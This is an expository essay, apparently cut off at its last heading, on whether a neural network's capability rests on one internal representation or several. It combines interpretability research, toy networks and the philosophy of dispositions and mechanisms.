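# Whether a learned capability in a neural network is one representation or several

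## The question and two networks that behave alike

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. People design the training procedure, but they do not specify the network's internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods for studying those workings have lagged behind what the networks can do. A network often shows the same capability (something it reliably does, or would do under suitable conditions, across a range of inputs) in many contexts, such as different subjects, languages or formats. Researchers would like to know whether one internal representation produces the capability in all of these contexts, or whether several separate representations produce behaviour that looks the same from outside.

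Suppose a language model, a network that reads and writes text, can mark false statements. It marks "Berlin is the capital of France" as false. When "I told the jury the correct information" is followed by the judgement "This is wrong", it marks that judgement as false too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses statements like these, along with claims about definitions, logic and fiction, to compare a model's internal states across kinds of truth. The two examples have little in common, since the first depends on a fact about a country and the second on a judgement about conduct. The model's answers alone cannot show whether it uses a single internal signal for "false" in both cases or separate signals for geography and ethics that lead to the same answer.

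### From an input to an activation

A language model receives text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a chain that starts with the input, a₀ = x, and then computes a₁ = f₁(a₀), a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the output. A layer's output for a given input is called its activation. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model that Ying and colleagues studied, the activation for one token is a list of 8,192 numbers. They took the activations at layer 33 and averaged them over the tokens of the model's response.

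An activation can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the entries in the list. A point with two entries could be drawn on a sheet of paper, and although one with 8,192 can't be drawn, the arithmetic is the same. A direction is a line in this space along which some property may vary, so that moving one way goes with "true", for example, and moving the other way goes with "false". A direction can mix a little of hundreds of entries and need not line up with any single one. The value along it is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A subspace is a set of directions taken together, such as a plane.

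Researchers also change activations directly. Steering adds a direction, scaled up or down, to the activation while the network runs, to change what the network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common way to compute this direction, which is to subtract the network's internal state on negative text from its state on positive text. The paper also says that steering tests whether a feature influences the output or is only correlated with it. Ablation sets a component to zero, or deletes the part of the activation that lies along some direction, to see what the network can no longer do. Steering and ablation usually last only as long as the run. Fine-tuning is more permanent because it changes the weights, by resuming training on a smaller and usually more specialised set of examples.

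### What represents, and what it represents

Some researchers use the word "feature" for a part of the network, such as a direction, and others use it for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or positive sentiment in a review. To clear up this ambiguity, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is what that state represents. For example, "7" and "VII" are two vehicles with the same content.

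This distinction splits the opening case into two questions. The question about content is whether the model represents falsehood when it handles geography, and whether it does when it handles ethics. The question about vehicles is whether the same numbers carry that content in both cases. Even if the model represents falsehood in both, it could use the same numbers or different ones.

A number inside a network can correlate with falsehood without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries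 information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. People use only the information about the streets to find their way, so the map represents only the streets. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties content to causes even more closely. It holds that, at least in some cases, the content of a vehicle (the state that does the representing) is captured by its causal role as a variable in a simplified causal model of the computation.

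So anyone who asks "one or several?" could be counting any of these:

- kinds of behaviour, meaning the things an observer would list the network as doing (marking false geography, marking false ethics, or just marking falsehoods);
- vehicles, meaning the internal states that carry the content;
- causal roles, meaning the jobs those states do in later computation.

The number of capabilities identified in a network's behaviour need not match the number of representations inside it. Philosophers disagree about when a capability is one thing and when it is many, so there is no agreement on how finely to divide behaviour.

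### Networks S and P

An activation of two numbers, (h1, h2), is enough to show that the counts can differ. Let the output be h1 + h2. Let t be +1 or −1, read as "true" or "false", and let there be two contexts, A and B, read as geography and ethics.

In network S, for "shared", the activation is (t, 0) in both contexts. In network P, for "parallel", it is (t, 0) in context A and (0, t) in context B.

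| Context | t | Activation in S | Activation in P | Output of S | Output of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| A | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The output is t in every row for both networks, so behaviour on these inputs cannot settle how many vehicles there are.

No input can separate S from P by their outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks whose output is W₂W₁x, where a first table of weights, W₁, turns the input x into the hidden activation and a second, W₂, turns the activation into the output. S and P fit this form if the input has one slot per context, so that x is (t, 0) in A and (0, t) in B. Both networks have W₂ = (1, 1), which adds h1 and h2. In S the rows of W₁ are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so h1 is the sum of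 the two slots and h2 is always zero. In P the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so h1 holds the first slot and h2 the second. The output depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, which is (1, 1) in both networks, so S and P agree even on unusual inputs with both slots filled.

Braun and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks, different hidden representations can produce the same function, and that one representation can also support different functions. The toy networks illustrate the second result. Changing the first output weight of S from 1 to −1 makes the network output −t, while its hidden activations stay the same. In nonlinear networks, too, hidden representations can change while behaviour stays the same. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out together,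 looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

That network reached its elephants because researchers pushed it there, and ordinary training might produce tidier networks. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They studied 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, that had learned to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were right every time. In each network, they looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the running answer. A group qualified if, when its values were replaced with values from a different sequence, the output followed that sequence more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. These are counts of units carrying one variable in one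 task, so they do not show any network using separate vehicles in separate contexts. But they do show that networks with equal, perfect scores can differ internally even when nobody has made them differ on purpose.

He and colleagues also quantified how much it helps to look inside a network. They built two noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs at a fixed delay after the input follow exactly the same probabilities. Setting the input and reading that output cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

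Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that nobody can distinguish with the interactions available. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. S and P form an equivalence class for someone who can only choose inputs and read outputs. Ablating h1 by setting it to zero distinguishes them, because S then outputs 0 in both contexts, while P outputs 0 in A and still outputs t in B.

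### How many there are in P

At the hidden layer, S has one vehicle for t and P has two, h1 in context A and h2 in context B. The two vehicles in P have the same causal role, since each is added to the output with a weight of 1. The output of P, like that of S, is a single quantity equal to t. "P has two representations of t" is therefore true at the hidden layer but false at the output, so a count of vehicles means little without saying where in the network it was made.

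One could fairly object that P has only one vehicle, even at the hidden layer. The sum h1 + h2 is itself a direction in P's activation space, the diagonal, and t varies along it in the same way in both contexts. Describing P by the diagonal alone is enough to predict its output, but it doesn't show that ablating h1 removes the capability in A and leaves it intact in B. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition into parts, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, the diagonal is good enough for some purposes, but the two-vehicle description is better for anyone who plans to remove part of the network.

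The counts can also differ in the other direction. Yetman imagines using his map of Toronto with the compass rose turned the wrong way round, and getting lost as reliably as he would otherwise have arrived. The map and what it represents stay the same, but its effect on where he ends up is reversed. The same could happen in a network if the activation carried t in h1 in both contexts, as in S, but a later layer added h1 to the output in context A and subtracted it in context B, with another signal marking the context. That network would have one vehicle with two causal roles, and an observer would list two kinds of behaviour.

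### What depends on the count

The question matters in practice because the answer can determine whether work done in one context holds in another. Suppose an engineer wants an alarm whenever t is −1 and, using examples from context A, builds a monitor that reads h1. The monitor also works in context B if the network is S, but if it is P, h1 is 0 throughout B and the alarm never sounds there. Mutual information, the standard measure of information and the one Yetman also uses, is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both contexts and both values of t are equally common, h1 gives the full one bit about t in S and half a bit in P.

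Real monitors do fail in this way when the inputs change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. The remedy was more varied training data and a better way of combining scores over many tokens. The change in how scores were combined suggests that the failure was partly due to the probes, so it doesn't establish that the model represents an attack differently in a long text.

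Now suppose someone repairs either network by fine-tuning its output weights on examples from context A only, until it outputs −t there. Because h2 is 0 in those examples, training changes only the first output weight, from 1 to −1. This also flips the output for context B in S, where B uses the same h1, but not in P. If the fine-tuning had instead changed only the first table of weights, B would have stayed the same in both networks, because the two contexts enter through different slots. A shared vehicle therefore allows repairs or damage to spread between contexts but doesn't guarantee that they will.

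Whether a safety test carries over also depends on the network. An ablation that removes a dangerous behaviour in context A is good evidence about B if the network resembles S, and poor evidence if it resembles P. Joshi and colleagues note that such failures are common in practice, where an ablation suppresses a behaviour on the test inputs but the circuit turns out to be brittle on others. Whether a capability counts as one representation may also depend on the intended use. Ying and colleagues suggest that directions which track truth across many subjects could be useful for monitoring a model but no good for steering it. Similarly, in P, h1 + h2 works as a monitor in both contexts, but setting h1 to zero changes the output only in A, because h1 is already 0 in B.

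## When a disposition counts as one or many

A disposition is a property something has if it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A capability is a disposition because it covers what a network would do as well as what it does. Philosophers' usual example is fragility. A glass vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. The fall is the stimulus, the breaking is the manifestation, and the underlying property that makes the vase break is the disposition's causal basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* gives the irregular atomic structure of the glass as an example of a causal basis.

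A vase that would break if it fell or if a soprano sang to it may have one disposition that appears under two conditions, or two dispositions with similar results. The same question arises for a network that marks false statements about both geography and ethics. Philosophers have proposed several ways of counting dispositions, which give different totals.

### Dispositions that do not show

According to the simple conditional analysis, the simplest account of dispositions, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C held. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed this analysis. If it were right, anyone could find out whether an object has a disposition by setting up C and watching for M.

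Most philosophers now reject the simple conditional analysis of dispositions because of counterexamples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. C. B. Martin's concerns an electrical wire, which counts as live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a dead wire is connected to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the analysis wrongly classes it as live. A second device makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, so the analysis wrongly classes that wire as dead. Philosophers call both devices finks, and George Molnar pointed out that a fuse is an example of the second.

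A mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. Mark Johnston's example is a glass cup in packing material, which is still fragile but would survive a fall. Alexander Bird's is a poison that keeps its power to kill even when a doctor gives the antidote in time. A mimic produces the behavior without the disposition. In Johnston's example, an angel watches a sturdy gold chalice and would shatter it if the chalice fell.

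Adding "in normal conditions" does not obviously rescue the analysis, because masks can be normal, as when people pack valuable glass. Saying "it would break, other things being equal" comes close to the empty claim that it would break unless it didn't. David Lewis's 1997 repair, quoted in Vetter's *Multi-track dispositions* (2013), puts the causal basis into the conditional. An object has the disposition if and only if it has some intrinsic property B (one that belongs to the object itself, whatever surrounds it) such that, if it received the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B together would cause the response. This handles the fuse, because the conditional now concerns what the live wire would do if it kept the property that the fuse removes. It does not by itself handle the packed cup, which keeps its structure and still does not break. Vetter reads Lewis as handling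 masks by including their absence in the stimulus, so that the disposition is to break on falling without packing.

A disposition can be present without manifesting, and something else can mimic its manifestation when it is absent, so behaviour alone does not show whether a network has it. If a network flags false statements about geography but not about ethics, its capability may cover only geography, or it may be general and masked by something in the ethical inputs. An ablation that ends a behaviour is similarly ambiguous, since it may have removed the disposition's causal basis or only blocked the path from that basis to the output.

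### Triggers and manifestations

Some biomedical databases define a disease as a disposition towards pathological processes, so their designers have to decide whether a disease that can take several courses is one entry or several. In *Representing dispositions*, Röhl and Jansen (2011) sort dispositions by how many kinds of trigger and how many kinds of manifestation they have. The irascible person in the table below is Vetter's example, and the others are theirs.

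| | One kind of manifestation | Several kinds of manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of trigger | A match lights when someone strikes it | Litmus paper turns various shades of red or blue on contact with a solution |
| Several kinds of trigger | An irascible person gets angry when people yell, disagree or ask for patience | A fragile object breaks, cracks or splinters when someone hits it or throws it on a hard surface |

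The match has a single-track disposition. Röhl and Jansen reserve "multi-track" for dispositions with several kinds of manifestation, but Vetter uses it for any disposition that no single conditional can adequately describe, which also covers the irascible person. Röhl and Jansen call it "polycausality" when more than one type of disposition leads to one type of manifestation. From the outside, polycausality can look exactly like one disposition with several triggers, so it is hard to tell whether a network that marks falsehoods in several subjects has one disposition or several.

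An example's place in the table depends on how finely one sorts the triggers. If each level of acidity counts as a separate trigger and each shade as a separate manifestation, litmus paper has a large family of single-track dispositions. Röhl and Jansen find this split natural enough for litmus, where the shades vary systematically with the acidity, but they resist it for diseases. They would count a disease that may bring fever, nausea or both as one disposition and list its possible manifestations, because a single underlying disorder is the causal basis of them all.

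### Vetter's argument from quantities

One might hope to count dispositions by counting the conditionals needed to describe them. Vetter argues that for almost any ordinary disposition the number is infinite. She sets two requirements for a single conditional, "if S happened to it, it would do M", to describe a disposition adequately:

1. Every object with the disposition would do M if S happened to it, other things being equal.
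2. Whenever an object manifests the disposition, it does M after S has happened to it.

"It would break if someone hit it with a hammer" may well be true of every fragile thing, but it fails the second requirement because a glass that breaks when a soprano sings manifests its fragility without a hammer. Widening the stimulus to "stress", which includes hammer blows, singing and changes of temperature, meets the second requirement but fails the first. On the standard account of such conditionals, "if A, then C" is true only if C holds in all the closest possible situations in which A holds. The closest situations in which a fragile vase is under stress may well include one where someone moves it to a warmer room, and the vase would not break there.

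Replacing fragility with something narrower, such as the disposition to break when struck, still leaves a range of cases, because every blow has some particular force. Philosophers call a general property such as being struck a determinable, and its specific forms, such as being struck with a force of exactly 2 newtons, its determinates. Suppose that in some conversation a vase counts as fragile if a blow of 10 newtons or less would break it, and that the most delicate vases break at 0.1 newtons. Of the three vases Vetter names, Meissen breaks at 1 newton or more, Ming breaks at 5 or more, and Amphora needs slightly more than 5. She then tries to find one conditional that fits them all.

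| Proposed stimulus | What goes wrong | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A blow of exactly 8.35 N | Breaking under any other force would not count | 2 |
| Any blow | Ming survives 2 N | 1 |
| A blow of at least 0.1 N | Ming survives 2 N | 1 |
| A blow of at least 10 N | Ming breaks at 8 N, and this would not count | 2 |
| A blow of at least 5 N | Amphora survives exactly 5 N; Meissen breaks at 2 N, and this would not count | 1 and 2 |
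| A blow of at most 10 N | Ming survives 2 N | 1 |
| A blow between 0.1 N and 10 N | Ming survives 2 N | 1 |

Setting a separate threshold for each vase doesn't capture what fragile things have in common. The conditional "if it received a blow at least as strong as the weakest that would break it, it would break" is true of Meissen, Ming and Amphora, but also of a block of concrete.

The argument applies to every disposition except those with a fully specific stimulus, such as breaking under exactly 8.35 newtons. Vetter says she has yet to see an ordinary disposition whose stimulus doesn't come in degrees. The capabilities of language models seem similar, since texts vary in length and sums vary in the size of their numbers. Counting conditionals would give every such capability the same infinite total, so it could not distinguish a network with one representation from a network with ten.

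### What a thing can do

Vetter concludes that philosophers should stop tying dispositions to conditionals. Dictionaries define "fragile" and "soluble" by what a thing can undergo, without mentioning stimuli. Vetter likewise proposes that a thing is fragile if and only if it can break easily. This is true if the thing breaks in some of the relevant possible situations, whereas a conditional is true only if it breaks in all the closest ones, so the variety of stimuli is no longer a problem. "Easily" comes in degrees, which one might measure by how close the nearest breaking situation is, or by the proportion of relevant situations in which the thing breaks. To deal with masks, she would hold the object's intrinsic features fixed and vary its surroundings as widely as possible.

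On Vetter's proposal, the manifestation alone determines which disposition a thing has, so fragility is one disposition because breaking is one kind of event. Vetter thinks manifestations are generally more unified than stimuli. This is plausible for breaking but helps less with a language model, which can output the same word, "false", after a claim about geography or a judgement about ethics. Under Vetter's rule, the model has one disposition if an observer describes both outputs as marking a falsehood and two if the observer describes them by subject. The rule provides no way to choose between these descriptions.

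### Many narrow powers or a few broad ones

Other philosophers would keep the conditionals and accept the many dispositions that result. On what Vetter calls the austere view, which she tentatively attributes to Brian Ellis, all powers are single-track, such as the power to break under exactly 8.35 newtons, and "fragile" is an umbrella term for many of them. On the liberal view, which she attributes to Bird, fragility is a real disposition but less fundamental than the single-track ones.

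Her best argument against both comes from physics. Coulomb's law is one formula for the force between any two charges at any distance. If the basic powers were as narrow as the power to repel a particular charge at exactly 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, it would be puzzling that infinitely many of them fit the same formula. If charge is one general power, the particular cases follow from it.

Buckareff (2021), in *Disentangling Dispositions from Powers*, also favours broad powers but counts dispositions differently. A sodium ion's positive charge lets it bond with chloride, iodide or bicarbonate ions and draws it towards the cathode in electrolysis. Buckareff counts this as one power but several dispositions. He treats a power as a real property of the object and a disposition as something people truly say of it, and each such statement picks out one manifestation of the power. He acknowledges that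 this is controversial, and that Molnar and the philosopher E. J. Lowe argued that every power is single-track.

The argument from Coulomb's law is weaker for neural networks. One network might add two-digit numbers by a single procedure, while another has memorised a separate answer for every pair. The first resembles charge and the second resembles Ellis's bunch of narrow powers, yet x + y describes the answers of both perfectly. It would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated powers in physics all obeyed one formula, but training would explain the same pattern in a network, because it rewards outputs that fit the formula however the network produces them.

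### One bearer with two causal bases

If behaviour can't settle the count, perhaps the causal basis can. This would be easy if a disposition were identical with its basis. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that it is not, and Friend and Kimpton-Nye, in *Dispositions and Powers*, sympathise with them. Their example is soporificity, the disposition to cause drowsiness. Opioids have it because of certain properties, but other substances cause drowsiness through different ones. If soporificity were identical with the property that makes opioids cause drowsiness, a sleeping pill that worked in another way could not be soporific. It seems better to treat soporificity as a second-order property, the property of having some property that causes drowsiness. Röhl and Jansen likewise hold that things with the same kind of disposition may have different kinds of basis,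 though things with the same kind of basis have the same kind of disposition.

Identifying a disposition with its basis does have an advantage, as Friend and Kimpton-Nye note. If soporificity were identical to its basis, it would share the basis's causal role, so there would be no worry that the drowsiness had two competing causes.

In the opioid example, the different bases are in different substances. A neural network may present a harder case, in which one bearer has two bases for the same disposition. A pill could likewise contain two drugs that cause drowsiness by different routes. If either drug is enough for anyone, the pill has a spare basis, and removing one drug makes no difference to who gets drowsy. If one drug works only in adults and the other only in children, removing either makes the pill useless for one of the two groups. Network P is like this second pill, because it has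 one vehicle for geography and another for ethics.

On the second-order view, a pill has one soporificity whether it contains one sleep-inducing drug or two, because either way it has some basis or other. If a disposition is identical with its basis, a pill with two such drugs has two soporificities. Lewis's repaired conditional doesn't help decide between these counts, because it requires only that there be some suitable property B, and one or several properties can meet that requirement.

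The second-order view lets engineers count a network's capabilities separately from the bases of those capabilities. An engineer can say that a network has one capability with two bases, and then ask what would survive an ablation. But the number of capabilities is no longer evidence of what would survive. It also depends on how the capabilities are described. Under a different description, the pill has two dispositions, one to make adults drowsy and one to make children drowsy, and each has a single basis.

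### What makes a power the one it is

Vetter's rule that the manifestation settles which disposition a thing has faces an older worry about what settles the manifestation. Lowe raised it against Bird's view that all properties are powers, and Azzano (2023) reconstructs the objection in *Individuating Powers*. If a power's identity depends on its manifestation, and all properties are powers, then the manifestation is itself a power whose identity depends on a further manifestation. This leads to an infinite regress or a circle. Lowe borrowed an analogy from Bertrand Russell, in which two people try to make a living by taking in each other's washing. Lowe's own solution was to accept that some properties are not powers. Ingthorsson, in *Regress of Pure Powers*, lists many other philosophers who have raised versions of the worry. In one version, knowing a power requires knowing its manifestation,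 which is another power, and so on.

Bird replied that the whole pattern of powers and manifestations can determine each power's identity, although no single manifestation can. The pattern can be drawn with a dot for each power and an arrow from each power to the one in which it manifests. If there are only two dots, each with an arrow to the other, swapping them changes nothing, so the pattern does not determine which is which. Suppose instead that there are three dots, with arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C back to B. No arrows lead to A, two lead to B and one leads to C, so the arrows alone distinguish the three dots. Mathematicians call a pattern like this asymmetric, and Bird claims that an asymmetric pattern determines the identity of every power in it.

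Critics reply that this is still circular. Azzano reports Matthew Tugby's objection that nobody can say which structure is meant without already saying which powers make it up. David Yates asks whether the structure or the powers come first, since a structure seems to need things to relate. Azzano thinks these objections mistakenly treat individuation as a relation between two objects. He argues that Bird has ways to answer them if individuation is instead the explanation of one fact by another.

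A language model's outputs avoid the regress because we can identify the word the model printed without mentioning a further power. The states between input and output are more vulnerable to the regress when researchers identify each one by its causal role, since that role consists largely of effects on other states. The inputs and outputs help to fix the pattern of causes, but symmetry can still make it impossible to tell from the pattern which state is which. In network P, swapping the two vehicles together with their input slots leaves the network unchanged. The pattern of causes shows that there are two vehicles, but we need the input labels to tell which one handles geography.

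### Several dispositions behind one effect

So far we have treated each manifestation as belonging to a single disposition. Martin and John Heil denied this, as did Stephen Mumford and Rani Anjum later. They held that dispositions manifest together with partners, a view that Austin (2015) examines and criticises in *Is Dispositional Causation Just Mutual Manifestation?*. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, water is disposed to dissolve salt, and the dissolving is the mutual manifestation of both. A match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen, and on this view the dryness and the oxygen are as responsible for the lighting as anything else. A disposition can also have quite different manifestations with different partners. For example, water puts out burning wood but makes an oil fire worse.

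If this is right, a single behaviour may need many dispositions, and finding one doesn't rule out others. Removing the oxygen stops a match from lighting, but the match's flammability isn't in the oxygen. Similarly, an ablation that ends a capability shows that the network needed the removed component, but not how many other components it needed.

Austin has two objections to letting one disposition have endlessly many manifestations. The first, which Lowe had also raised, is that someone could then claim that each object has just one disposition, responsible for everything it does. The second is that the view's defenders haven't explained what makes such different manifestations belong to the same property. Buckareff's version seems more vulnerable to both objections because he counts even masking as a manifestation. He holds that a power that fails to show because of some partner is manifesting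 in a different way, so every new mask adds another manifestation.

Austin describes a tidier alternative, the vector model, though he does not endorse it. The model, which has its roots in Molnar's work, separates manifestations from effects. A disposition's manifestation is the contribution it makes, which is always of the same kind, and the effect is the sum of all the contributions. In a cold room, for example, a radiator, shut windows and lit candles each raise the temperature by some amount while a fan lowers it, and the room becomes warm if the sum passes a threshold. The model suits neural networks rather well, since much of their arithmetic consists of weighted sums. It also means that we should count the contributions, which an observer who sees only the total cannot do.

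### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the conditional analysis to language models. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model tries to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at adding them, which does not require the model to have a will or an intention.

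One proposed behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change its input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. Suppose a user asks "what is 23 + 34" and the model answers 57. If it is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. Now suppose the user first tells the model to answer 57 to everything. The model again gives the correct answer, but replacing 23 with 24 makes no difference, so it was not trying to add.

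To evaluate a capability, a tester decides what counts as success, writes many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts. The tester then discards the outputs where the model was not trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions.

The requirement of trying is meant to exclude success by coincidence, which does happen. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, a language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on three shortcuts, one of which was to answer yes whenever the sentences shared enough words, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

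The conditional form also allows for masks, such as a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce such outputs, but the model itself keeps it. According to Harding and Sharadin, fine-tuning on human preferences between outputs works differently. For most capabilities, it makes the model less likely to try but leaves "if the model tries, it succeeds" as true as before. They admit that a perfect version of this training would be a problem for the conditional. If no prompt could get a model to try to produce hate speech, we would want to say it had lost the ability, yet the conditional might still be true. Philosophers know this problem from human abilities. Harding and Sharadin say they could respond by requiring that the model can succeed through an action that is practically available to it, meaning one it has some real probability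 of performing.

This account probably can't be used to count capabilities, because the tester has to name a capability before getting a verdict on it. A tester who asks separately about marking falsehoods in geography, in ethics and in general could get three positive verdicts, and nothing in the account determines whether these are three capabilities, two, or one under three descriptions. The requirement that a single set of background conditions must work for all the queries is only a weak test of unity, because Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs. One strategy could therefore use one prompt for geography and a very different prompt for ethics.

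The account can distinguish two descriptions of what a model is doing, such as adding and repeating 57, when some change to the input makes them predict different outputs. When no change does, Harding and Sharadin accept that the behavioural test cannot separate them. They also say that if someone's rule of thumb gave the right answer on every vase, it would be fair to credit him with the ability to detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model with two rules of thumb that together covered every case would have the ability, just as a model with a single rule that covered them all would. Harding and Sharadin expect that finding the best explanation of a model's output may require researchers to look inside the model and intervene on its representations.

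## Whether separate mechanisms make separate capacities

Looking inside a network can settle how many capabilities it has only if the number of mechanisms determines the number of capabilities. Neuroscientists often reason as though it does, concluding that a supposedly single capacity is really two when they find that two distinct mechanisms produce it. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, calls this a common but rarely stated assumption and argues that it holds in some cases and fails in others. A mechanism here is a set of parts that together do something none of them could do alone. It realises a capacity if exercising the capacity consists in the mechanism's working. For example, pumping blood consists in the heart contracting and its valves moving.

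### H.M. and the splitting of memory

Henry Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., had epileptic seizures that threatened his life, and in 1953 a surgeon removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards H.M. could still read and write, he remembered much of his childhood, and his IQ did not fall and may have risen. But he permanently lost the ability to form lasting memories of facts and events, though he could still learn new skills. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before.

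Psychologists call memory for facts and events declarative and memory for skills procedural. They had drawn this distinction before they studied H.M., but his case seemed to show that it matched a division in the brain. Craver reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Damage can disrupt declarative and procedural memory independently.
2. If damage can disrupt two things independently, distinct mechanisms realise them.
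3. So distinct mechanisms realise declarative and procedural memory.
4. Any instance of a natural kind has exactly one realiser, so two realisers mean two kinds.
5. So declarative and procedural memory are distinct kinds of memory.

A natural kind is a category that marks a real division in the world, as gold does. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is a plant that gardeners don't want. Craver wants to restrict step 4, which he calls "No Dissociable Realization". Even without that restriction, the step requires only that we split a kind that has two realisers, not that we merge two kinds that share one, so it leaves open whether rusting, burning and breathing are a single kind. *Is memory a natural kind?* (2011) takes the splitting further and argues that memory as a whole is not a natural kind, since the systems that produce memories determine what kinds of memory there are.

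### Single and double dissociations

H.M.'s case alone does not establish step 1. It is a single dissociation, in which damage removes one ability and spares another, and a single mechanism could produce that pattern if one task demanded more of it. Suppose remembering facts required the mechanism to work at 70% strength, and learning skills required only 30%. An injury that left it at 50% would end the ability to remember facts but spare the ability to learn skills.

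A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern, which no amount of damage to this one mechanism could produce. Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire reported one in 1996. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the training session but failed to learn the task, which was to forecast the weather from a set of cards, while people with amnesia learned the task but remembered little of the session.

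Even a double dissociation doesn't guarantee separate mechanisms. Craver notes David Plaut's 1995 argument that one can independently disrupt categories of memory that share a single neural network. Something similar can happen in network S, where the input slots for geography and ethics both feed h1. Cutting the connection from the geography slot makes S fail only on geography, and cutting the one from the ethics slot makes it fail only on ethics. This perfect double dissociation shows only that the routes into h1 are separate, and one would have to damage the vehicles themselves to find out whether they are separate too.

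### The self and the two kidneys

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar evidence in 1998 to argue that the self is an illusion. A circle looks up to 30% larger when surrounded by small circles than when surrounded by large ones. Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues found that when people reached for a poker chip in the place of the central circle, their finger and thumb opened by the right amount whatever surrounded it. Ramachandran also discussed DF, a woman with brain damage from carbon monoxide who couldn't recognise shapes by sight but could put a letter through a slot without error. One mechanism therefore seems to support conscious recognition while another guides the hand. If a natural kind can have only one realiser, then no single self both recognises objects and guides the hand.

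Craver thinks the evidence for two mechanisms is, if anything, better for the self than for memory, but he doubts that this makes the self two things. Psychologists still rely on the concept of a self when they study how children develop or whether animals recognise themselves in mirrors. People also count a mouse as one animal even though it contains innumerable mechanisms. Perhaps the self is a bundle of separable capacities.

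He avoids the problem by applying step 4 to activities but not to entities. Remembering is an activity, and its mechanism includes only the parts that help to explain it. Some of the parts that explain how people learn skills are irrelevant to how they recall facts, and vice versa, so there are two mechanisms and two kinds of memory. A mouse is an entity, and everything inside its skin is part of it, whether or not it helps to explain anything. If the self is an entity too, H.M. lost one of its capacities but kept his self. By this rule, a language model is one thing however many mechanisms it contains, but marking falsehoods is an activity and could turn out to be two. The rule is less firm than it looks, because much depends on whether something is described as an activity or an entity. Someone who thought of memory as a store would be describing an entity, and could resist splitting it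 on the same grounds.

Separate mechanisms don't always make separate capacities. Disease can damage one kidney and spare the other, yet it seems reasonable to say that a person has two mechanisms of the same kind that jointly filter the blood, not two kinds of filtering. A pile of sand with ten sizes of grain still has one mass. Craver also imagines two components that are each necessary for some activity but run so erratically alone that nobody could say what either does. He concludes that people will split a capacity only if they can also distinguish the parts by their surroundings or their history. Memory for skills (procedural memory) and memory for facts pass this test. People learn skills by doing things and facts by encountering them, and procedural memory evolved much earlier, since even sea slugs have it.

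Network P also passes, because different subjects trigger its two vehicles. This makes it eligible for splitting but doesn't prove that it has two capacities. A network that carried truth in both numbers for every subject would be more like the kidneys.

### Where convention enters

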